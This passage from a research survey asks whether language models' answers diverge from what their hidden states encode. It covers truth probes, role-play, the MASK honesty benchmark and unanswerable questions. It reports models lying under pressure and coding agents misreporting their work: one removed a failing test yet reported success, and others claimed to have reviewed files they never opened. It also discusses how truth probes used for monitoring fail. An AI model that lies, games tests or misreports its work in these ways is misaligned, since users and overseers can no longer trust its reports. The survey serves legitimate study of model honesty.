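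The other two models in the table gained much less, and GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the margin of error. But Llama-2-7B did better on all 14 datasets when the researchers read its answer at layer 19 instead of at the final layer. Even in GPT-J, switching off the late layers left a gap of 16 points, so late copying explains less than half of the original difference.

It is also debatable whether the final answers were mistakes. If forty examples in a row call positive reviews "negative", continuing the pattern may be the correct response. The right answer in the middle layers shows that the model can still classify the text, but not that the later layers are malfunctioning. A newer study, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), uses addition problems in which every answer is off by one, and identifies two more groups of heads that help to process false examples.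 It also warns against disabling the copying heads to make a model more truthful, because these heads contribute to useful abilities such as solving ciphers and adding in base 8.

### Playing a historical character

A model playing Charles Darwin will deny all knowledge of DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a role also changes a truth probe's output. They used ten historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected.

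The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen 3 8B as a check. The researchers put the models in character in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the person
- up to 32 answered questions about the person's life
- further training on 300 answers written in character
- a longer "character training", which teaches the model a written account of the person's outlook

For comparison they included emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, here bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in general.

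They set the probe's scale so that 0 was the average score of false statements and 1 the average of true ones. They also tested behaviour. The researchers inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model stood by it. A separate test checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering a later question. For Llama, the results were:

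| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended (percent) | Claims used in reasoning (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

After training on 300 answers, Llama identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, yet it retracted most of the character's false beliefs when challenged. The same models defended 65 percent of the statements that were both true and acceptable to the character, so a general habit of backing down doesn't explain the retractions. They often retracted a claim while still speaking as the character. In this case, a follow-up question brought out latent knowledge without access to hidden states.

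The system prompt alone also produced the right identity every time. With this prompt, false statements the character believed kept higher probe scores than false statements the character would have rejected, for all 15 characters. But the two sets of scores stayed close together, and the believed statements didn't move into the range of true ones.

Character training went further, making Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The size of the internal change is less certain. The paper also gives 0.124 as the difference between the two kinds of false statement at layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where the probe worked, the difference was 0.201. The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for emergent misalignment come from other statements,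 and the probe figure comes from ones that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

The probe seems to respond to plausibility as well as truth. After the training on 300 answers, the characters' false beliefs averaged a score of 0.43. The training had raised that average by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before any role-play, well above the average false statement. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, so the change in a score is better evidence than its level.

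### Truth readings that reverse during a conversation

Larger changes appear in Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained probes on yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question they gave Gemma 3 27B both possible answers in turn, and read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". Their measure is the margin, added up over all questions:

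margin = probe score of the right answer − probe score of the wrong answer

If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −3, and the probe labels the false answer as true.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user declares it "opposite day" and the model gives two inverted answers. Gemma's accuracy on general facts dropped from 99 to 12 percent, and the probe's margin turned negative. The probe may have learned to detect the expected reply, which in ordinary prompts is also the true one. So they trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, to find a direction that tracked factual truth in both.

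They then replayed two scripted conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma's accuracy before and after was (in percent):

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness talk | After chakras talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
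| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The new probe still sorted general facts correctly, but its margin turned negative on questions about the topic of each conversation. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect, so the script wasn't the cause. The chakras result is more useful here because there is no agreed answer to whether a language model has conscious experiences, and the researchers had to count denial as correct.

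In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's reading switched back and forth with the side Gemma was taking. Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that hidden states adapt to the current role than that the model gained and lost knowledge at every turn. Stories affected the readings much less, and the margin barely moved after Gemma had apparently written one about a civilisation inside the sun. In the chakras conversation, the margin recovered substantially but not completely when the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies.

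Burns and colleagues' method, which uses unlabelled data, was no more robust. It often did worse than chance on the conversation's topic, and sometimes on general facts too. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, so larger models may be more prone to it. But the study covers only a few conversations, and it reads hidden states after the answer has been supplied, so it can't show that these states cause the model's answers.

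Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller changes from prompted roles. One likely reason is that a system prompt only describes a character, whereas in the replayed conversations the model has already made the strange claims itself, over several turns. The studies also used different models and topics. The difference is less likely to come from where the researchers read the hidden states, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn.

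### What the model still knows

When a prompt says that it is opposite day, the model's answer changes, but a suitable probe can still find the truth in the same run. "Latent knowledge" here simply means information that is in the hidden states while the model gives the wrong answer.

After the chakras conversation, Gemma's stated answers and the probe are both wrong. The evidence that Gemma knows better comes from outside the conversation, where it answered 77.8 percent of the same questions correctly. Its weights haven't changed, so a fresh prompt can still bring the information back, and in that sense its answers diverge from what it knows. But there is no evidence that the right answer was present in the model when it gave the wrong one. Another probe might find it, though the researchers designed this one to withstand a reversal of behaviour and it still failed, which is a reason for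 doubt.

Anyone who claims that a model has latent knowledge therefore has to specify both the test and its context. A probe used to monitor a long conversation could classify the false claims as true, whereas asking the same question in a new conversation would expose them. A new conversation doesn't help with facts that the model learned only in the old one, such as the contents of a document the user supplied. Including those facts in the new prompt may solve the problem, provided the prompt leaves out whatever caused the reversal.

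### Reasons to say something false

MASK applies the fresh-context test to 1,500 examples. Each concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). Neutral questions establish what Ren and colleagues call the model's belief. A separate pressure prompt then creates a situation in which a false statement would serve some other aim, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. Another language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. The benchmark records a lie if the reply under pressure contradicts the neutral answer, but not if the reply is evasive or the neutral answers are inconsistent.

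Among the ten models that Ren and colleagues list, lie rates ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate on the neutral questions (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). The rates are approximate because the automated marking agreed with human marking in only 86 percent of 150 sampled cases.

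The usual MASK score is 100 percent minus the lie rate, which makes models look more forthcoming than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73 percent, but no model stated its belief openly in more than 46 percent of cases. At least 27 points of Claude's score must therefore come from cases where it evaded or had no consistent belief. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, also includes a warning that unclear beliefs raise the score.

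Scores for newer models vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45 percent for Code World Model and 88 percent for gpt-oss-120b. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model beat every other Claude model tested on nearly all the card's honesty measures. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven recent models. Most fit the earlier pattern, in which honesty falls as computing power rises, but two are highly accurate and much more honest than the pattern predicts. Developers' choices in post-training seem to affect honesty more than model size does.

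Honesty under pressure hasn't improved steadily either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew to be false.

MASK can count a statement as a lie even when it doesn't diverge from what the model knows. The benchmark compares the statement with the model's own answer to a neutral question, and if that answer was wrong, a statement that contradicts it could even be true. Highly capable models answered more than 70 percent of the neutral questions correctly, so most of their lies probably do diverge from something they know. In 274 of the 1,000 published examples, though, the prompt supplies the facts and there are no neutral questions. These examples test whether a model passes on what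 it has just read, which depends little on stored knowledge.

Many of the lies may also come from the model following instructions. Scale Labs reports that 15 to 25 percent of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those requesting disinformation, directly ask the model to take a position it would otherwise reject. A model that writes a false article on request has produced a falsehood that someone could use to deceive others, but it hasn't answered a question wrongly. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't measure it separately. The examples closest to ordinary questions are those where the situation gives the model a motive to misreport a well-known fact.

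Ren and colleagues tried to ensure that pressure changed only what a model said. They excluded prompts that claimed new evidence, since these could give a model a legitimate reason to revise its answer. After GPT-4o replied, they also sent it a follow-up message that took it out of its role and asked whether it had been truthful. Its reports matched the benchmark's labels in 84 percent of the cases labelled clearly honest or clearly lying. This suggests that GPT-4o, unlike Gemma after the chakras conversation, could still retrieve its neutral answer immediately after contradicting it. But GPT-4o could sometimes have inferred from the prompt alone that the situation called for a lie.

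*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adding a general push towards honesty to Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states raised its score on MASK from 54 percent to between 76 and 81, depending on the method. The gains were largest for well-known facts and for facts supplied in the prompt. The push came from other scenarios and didn't contain the answers, so the model must still have had access to many of them under pressure. It is uncertain whether the same push would work late in a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when no conversation came before them. After the chakras conversation, pushing Gemma in that direction made it more likely to answer "no".

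## Unanswerable questions, authorship and reports on the model's own work

A model can answer some questions from the prompt or the record of its own work, such as whether a maths problem leaves out a number or whether a file was missing. When it gets one of these wrong, the reason can't be a gap in its memory, though it may never have worked out what the information implied.

### Questions without an answer

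*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives three reasons a question can be unanswerable. The question may leave out something essential, the passage it refers to may not contain the answer, or the answer may be something nobody can know. In each case a model should usually abstain, which means declining to answer and explaining why.

An informal experiment posted on a web forum tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,369 questions, about 1,030 of which had no definite answer, for instance because they concerned the future or a matter of taste. The model abstained on only 24.4 percent of these unanswerable questions, although a linear probe on its hidden state at the end of the question separated them from the answerable ones with 97.4 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the probe's accuracy on the two kinds). The probe placed the unanswerable questions that the model answered slightly further towards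 the "unanswerable" end of the scale than the ones it declined, so the signal was no weaker when the model failed to abstain.

A model can detect that a question has no answer and still give one, because detecting this and producing the reply are separate computations. A question that begins "In which year will" makes a year a likely continuation, even if the hidden state also encodes that the question is unanswerable. That signal affects the reply only if training has connected it to phrases such as "I don't know". The forum post suggests that such phrases are rare in web text and that post-training rewards any answer over none, but it doesn't test either idea.

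*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that pushing hidden states along a direction that marks unanswerable questions made models abstain. This is some evidence of a connection between the direction and abstention. But the researchers chose the direction partly for this effect, so the result doesn't show how much models normally rely on it.

The 97.4 percent figure probably overstates how well Llama distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. Only the answerable questions came from existing trivia datasets, so the probe could have learned to recognise the style of each source. Replying to an unanswerable question also isn't always an error, since a model can reasonably discuss a matter of taste.

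In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on competition maths problems and on versions of the same problems with a flaw, such as a missing number or an impossible condition. They instructed the models not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they made up missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. At other times they kept going over the same problem until they reached the 10,000-token limit, even after writing that the problem might lack information.

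To test whether the models had noticed the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had got stuck, the model correctly answered "I don't know" when interrupted. Probes on the hidden states also became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most ended above 80 percent. By then the probes may partly have been detecting doubts the model had already written down, but those doubts are also evidence that the model had noticed something wrong.

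The researchers then used a probe to monitor the reasoning and nudged the model towards abstaining when the probe flagged a problem as unanswerable (figures in percent):

| Model | Abstains on flawed problems | With the nudge | Solves sound problems | With the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
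| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

For the Llama model, abstentions rose by 44 points and correct explanations of the flaw by 39. A probe score doesn't specify what the flaw is, so the model must have found it by itself, though perhaps sometimes only after the nudge. The correct explanations are therefore stronger evidence of latent knowledge than the probe's accuracy alone.

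In both Qwen families, the 14-billion-parameter model abstained more often than the smaller one. On a set of easier word problems, the two Qwen3 models abstained on 80 and 82 percent of the flawed ones without any help. So the gap may be even smaller in the largest current models, which neither experiment covered.

### False premises

A question can also take something false for granted. "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no answer, because she won two. A model that gives a year may still reply "two" when asked how many she won, in which case its first answer diverged from what it knew. Answering the question as asked means accepting its premise, as with the teacher's request for ideas for "my visual learners".

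*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes earlier research in which models had difficulty identifying and refuting false premises. In one study of health questions, models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. This resembles sycophantic agreement, because the premise conveys a belief that the user hasn't stated separately. But agreement rates don't show how often a model agreed despite having the correct information.

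### Would a lower threshold be enough?

Perhaps models' tendency to abstain does increase on the questions where they should abstain, but stays below the threshold for doing so. A misplaced threshold of this kind caused many of the errors that Villuri and colleagues' small model made on logic problems.

The forum results don't fit this explanation. Llama abstained on 27.4 percent of the answerable questions and 24.4 percent of the unanswerable ones. If reluctance to abstain were the only problem, it should still have abstained more often on the unanswerable questions. It may have been declining trivia questions whose answers it couldn't recall, which would be sensible but has little to do with whether an answer exists.

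The maths results are more compatible with a threshold. In the failed runs, the models still produced "I don't know" when interrupted, but less often and with less confidence than in the successful runs. A lower threshold would help only if "I don't know" was less likely on sound problems, which this comparison doesn't test because it covers only flawed ones.

A study of models that process speech measures how much of a gap comes from a poor cut-off or other decision rule, and how much from information that never reaches the output scores. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) splits the gap between a probe and the stated answer into these two parts, in that order:

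gap = (best rule using the answer scores − stated answer) + (probe − best rule using the answer scores)

Each term is a level of performance. On the same set of emotional speech recordings, Qwen2-Audio lost 20 points to the first cause and 6 to the second, while Phi-4-MM lost 7.5 to the first and 37 to the second. So even on a single task, the threshold can explain most of the gap in one model and little of it in another. The threshold's share of the gap may well vary between models for abstention too.

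### Was this text written by an AI?

Laubrock's main experiment, which accompanied the one on negated statements, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI versions. The scores are again d-prime values, with 0 for guessing. For the answers, the table gives the range over the six models on the same plain prompt:

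| Texts | Probes (median) | Answers, base models | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes distinguished human texts from AI texts well, but the models' answers mostly didn't, and several models gave "AI" a higher probability for human texts than for AI texts. Changing the decision threshold could not fix this reversal. It appears more in the models' probabilities than in their replies, because in 23 of the 36 cases the model gave nearly every text the same answer.

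Post-training lowered d-prime by 0.34 on average, with a decline in 14 of the 18 comparisons. When Laubrock changed the prompt, the average drop over three wordings was fairly similar, at 0.29, but d-prime fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

In a pilot test, four commercial models labelled at most 16 percent of the AI chat messages as AI-written. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised almost none of their own messages. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still separated AI messages from human ones, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold would have helped it considerably. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC was below chance, between 0.20 and 0.34, so a lower threshold would have made it label human messages as AI-written more readily than AI ones.

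It is less clear that the open models knew who had written the texts. A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the information the probes found was largely ordinary style. The probes needed labels to learn which style belonged to which author, and a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages the wrong way round in the Gemma and Qwen models. The hidden states contained cues to authorship, but perhaps nothing that meant "written by an AI" in every kind of text.

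Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult sentences as signs of AI authorship, but in the chat messages, long words and adjectives were more typical of the students. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, though the study couldn't test this. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved the ranking of chat messages in 8 of 11 cases, which suggests that the models were partly wrong about what AI text looks like.

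### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock then tested whether training could change how a model uses these cues. The starting point was the OLMo 2 7B base model, which received further training on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions also saw about 2,000 judgements of whether a German news text was by a human or an AI, with either correct or random labels. The d-prime of their answers, averaged over three training runs, was:

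| Test texts | No added judgements | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News texts not used in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on the correct labels made the model much better at judging newspaper segments and textbook summaries, including texts from generators that weren't in the training examples. It also made the model's ranking of chat messages worse than chance. A probe fitted to chat messages still reached a d-prime of 1.32 in this model, so the training hadn't erased the information.

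The model seems to have applied the cues for news to chats, where they lead to the wrong answer. To check this, Laubrock fitted a probe to news texts in the original base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated with the answers of models trained with correct labels (rank correlation 0.68), but not with those of models trained with random labels (0.04). Word counts from the same news texts predicted the answers less well (0.32). Training apparently connected the answer to a signal already present in the base model.

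Divergence can therefore arise from entirely correct training data. A developer who tested the model only on news would see near-perfect results. But the experiment doesn't explain the decline after ordinary post-training. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline, and a search of OLMo 2's full set of 939,344 example conversations found no requests to judge whether an AI wrote a text.

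### Reports on the model's own work

When an AI agent reports on a finished task, it is answering an implicit question about what it did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

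When a model leaves an obstacle out of its report, the report diverges from what the model knows only if it had registered the obstacle. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the finding as a tendency to "omit known obstacles", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but neither phrase establishes what the models represented when they wrote their reports. The effect of the Codex instructions is better evidence. If the instructions ask only for obstacles in general, a model that then names the missing file must have had that information. But the instructions might also make the model track problems better while it works, in which case the earlier omissions could have been oversights.

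In individual cases, a model's written reasoning can show whether it knew what its report left out. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent. In one session, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a test because the test was failing. Moments later, it told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick, and didn't mention the failure.

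Other reports can be shown to be false, but they don't reveal what the model had registered. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared their reports with the record of which files they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user, so about half of all runs produced a misleading report. Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that had opened every file.

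*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files but reported that it had read the full source code. It missed all four planted defects, including one in a file it had opened. Its action record listed the files it had opened, but it would have had to compare that list with the full set to notice the gap, and it may never have done so. A simple test would be to ask the agent which files it hadn't opened.

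## Whether internal probes hold across kinds of question

A probe can show that a model's answer diverges from what the model knows only if the probe still works on the questions the model gets wrong. Researchers usually train truth probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Models tend to fail on questions that contain a misconception, a negation or a user's opinion. If the probe also fails on these questions, a disagreement between the probe and the answer may be the probe's mistake. Probes trained without negated statements have labeled some of them backwards, and a long conversation can reverse a probe's readings.

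### What a probe can learn instead of truth

Any feature that always accompanies truth in a probe's training examples separates them as well as truth itself. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *c* be +1 for a statement that sounds plausible and −1 for one that doesn't. A probe that responds to both gives

score = a × t + b × c

Suppose a probe scores a statement as *a* × *t* + *b* × *c*, where *t* is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and *c* is +1 if it is plausible and −1 if it is implausible. If every true training statement is plausible and every false one implausible, *t* and *c* are always equal and the score is (*a* + *b*) × *t*. The training data then can't determine how much each weight contributes to the sum. A popular misconception is false but plausible, so its score is (*a* − *b*) × *t*. The probe classifies it correctly only if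 *a* is larger than *b*, and tests on statements whose truth and plausibility match can't reveal whether it is.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe can't distinguish the truth from the answer a prompt prescribes if the two coincide in its training data. Only test cases in which they differ can show which one the probe has learned.

Besides plausibility, a probe can learn confidence instead of truth, because a model is usually more confident about things it gets right. It can also learn wording, such as length or the word "not". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), eight earlier truth and deception probes differ most in the make-up of their training data, which affects how well they separate the intended concept from irrelevant ones.

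Resemblance to common text is another candidate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and added typos, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the manner of "Much to learn, you still have". They measured how unfamiliar the result was to the model by its perplexity, which rises as the model gives the text's tokens lower probabilities:

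perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. When the researchers altered the statements, the AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and this trend held across ten models and four datasets. They retrained the probes on the altered text, so a mismatch between training and test wording can't explain the drop. The drop also occurred on questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form.

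P(True), where the model is prompted to judge the statement, lost accuracy faster than the probes, so asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem. Some of the loss may be real, since a model can't judge a garbled sentence it can't understand. But a weak probe reading on an oddly worded question is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

### Removing the cues from a benchmark

TruthfulQA is a natural choice for training or testing a probe on misconceptions, but its right and wrong answers differ in style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier without the questions, using only six features of the answers, including their length and how often they contain negations or hedges. On 790 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it classified 68.9 percent of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. The number of negations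 mattered most, because the right reply to a misconception is often a denial.

The researchers then removed the pairs that most reinforced these patterns, leaving 476. On the cleaned set, the same classifier was right 52.2 percent of the time and had an AUROC of 0.528, close to chance.

To see whether the cues affect probes, Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine language and text-embedding models, once with the full set and once with the cleaned one. They tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a typical true one and the reverse, and on another 131 pairs with natural wording. For three of the models and the six-feature classifier, the accuracy was (in percent):

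| Classifier | Reversed cues, full set | Reversed cues, cleaned set | Natural wording, full set | Natural wording, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| Six features only | 0 | 0 | 59.5 | 67.9 |

With Llama's representations and the full training set, the classifier did far worse than chance on the reversed pairs, so it was relying more on style than on truth. Cleaning the training set helped significantly for five of the nine models. Training on a random subset of the same size didn't help with Llama, so the improvement came from removing the cues. But Llama's classifier still scored below 50 percent after cleaning, which suggests it had learned other cues that the six features don't cover.

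On naturally worded questions, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine, so a researcher who tested only on such questions wouldn't have noticed the problem. A probe that favours denials could also pick the right answer to a misconception even if the model had never learned the correction, which would make ignorance look like divergence.

Other datasets have the same weakness. In HaluEval, a set of accurate and invented answers, the invented ones average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 on this dataset. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that a classifier using only counts of words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 public safety datasets.

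### A third class for what the model doesn't know

An ordinary truth probe has to classify every statement as true or false, even when the model knows nothing about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built a probe with a third class, "neither". They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three datasets on city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings. For the third class, they wrote statements about invented entities that the models couldn't have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

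Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions behind common probes: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, that the labels people assign match what the model has stored, and that the signal is at the last token. Their probe uses every token, learns a separate direction for each of three classes, and turns the scores into probabilities. It can also return several labels when the prediction is uncertain.

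The common probes did moderately well on new statements from the dataset they had trained on, but transferred poorly to the other datasets. They often classified statements about invented entities as true or false with high confidence. In some settings they did worse than asking the model a multiple-choice question. The models' own answers weren't reliable either, since they favoured one option; Qwen2.5-14B, for example, chose "false" too often. The three-class probe transferred better, and its directions for truth and falsehood weren't opposites.

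The comparison somewhat favours the new probe, because the common probes were trained only on true and false statements. A standard classifier trained on true, false and "neither" statements did about as well at the last token, though it transferred less well. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from including "neither" examples. Invented names may also look unusual, so a probe could recognise them by their spelling rather than by the model's lack of knowledge. Still, the errors on invented entities matter for measuring divergence, because a two-way probe will sometimes guess correctly by luck when the model's answer is wrong.

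### General and specific truth directions

Researchers disagree about whether models have one direction for truth or many. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general directions and ones specific to a kind of question. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four.

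The same probes almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic agreement, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers tested them on science and mathematics questions, comparing cases in which the model had changed its original answer to match a user's with cases in which it had kept its answer.

The result was similar when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the user's expectation and counted as lies. On that test, a probe that followed literal truth would score near 0, and one that followed the user's expectation would score near 1. A score of about 0.55 means the probes followed neither consistently.

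A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so a general direction exists, even though training on one kind doesn't find it. But the probe's training data included examples of every kind it was tested on, so this result doesn't show that it would work on a new kind.

Ying and colleagues could explain nearly all the differences in transfer with a measure of similarity between two probes' weights, w₁ and w₂:

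similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data, so this is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary angle between the probes' weights. However, calculating it requires a probe already trained on the target kind of question, so it can't be used to predict whether a probe will work on a kind without labels.

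Post-training seems to make truth probes transfer less well to sycophancy. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic agreement in the base versions of Llama's 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes also transferred much less well to statements that take several steps to check, such as a count of how many of six listed cities are in Germany.

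One proposal for improving transfer is to train probes on a few directions in the hidden state instead of the whole state. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had two small Llama models answer questions as deceptive and honest characters, such as a "spin doctor" and a "fact checker", and did the same with sycophantic and critical ones. They averaged the hidden states for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They then trained probes using only each response's position along those directions.

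On five deception and five sycophancy datasets, the three-number probes transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Their accuracy was sometimes lower when they were trained and tested on the same dataset, probably because three numbers can't capture cues specific to that dataset. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. Some test sets had only 22 to 40 examples, so individual gains are uncertain. The probes detect a style of behaviour, so one could flag a reply as sycophantic without showing which answer the model would otherwise have given.

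### Larger models and more labels

Wu and Wei avoided most word cues by building pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". Each wrong answer is the right answer for someone else. They also reserved whole relations, such as who is married to whom, for testing, so the probe can score well only if what it learned from some kinds of fact transfers to others.

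They define probe error as 1 minus the AUROC. With a million labelled examples, the error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 in the largest, with 72 billion. For a model with N billion parameters, it roughly followed

E(N) = 0.147 × N^(−0.216)

Each doubling of model size cut the error by about 14 percent. Larger models have probably also learned more of the facts, so this doesn't prove that they make a given fact easier for a probe to read.

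With fewer labels, D, the error was approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this gives an error of about 0.25 with 2,000 labels and 0.10 with a million. A probe trained on too few examples can therefore miss a fact the model has stored. The constants differ between model families, and a simpler probe needed fewer labels to approach its lowest error.

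The same pattern held for five other tasks, including sycophancy, but Wu and Wei trained a separate probe for each. Their formulas predict how well a probe will do on the task it was trained for, but not whether a truth probe will work when a user states a wrong opinion. In the sycophancy data, the assistant's agreement was scripted, so the model itself hadn't given up a correct answer.

### Hidden knowledge or a second predictor

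*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the favourable interpretation that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model was unable to determine the truth, because linear probes can separate true from false statements in the early to middle layers. The information may be lost, or become harder to read, in later layers. The results on held-out relations support this view, as do those on Gekhman and colleagues' short factual questions, where classifiers that used only the text did no better than chance.

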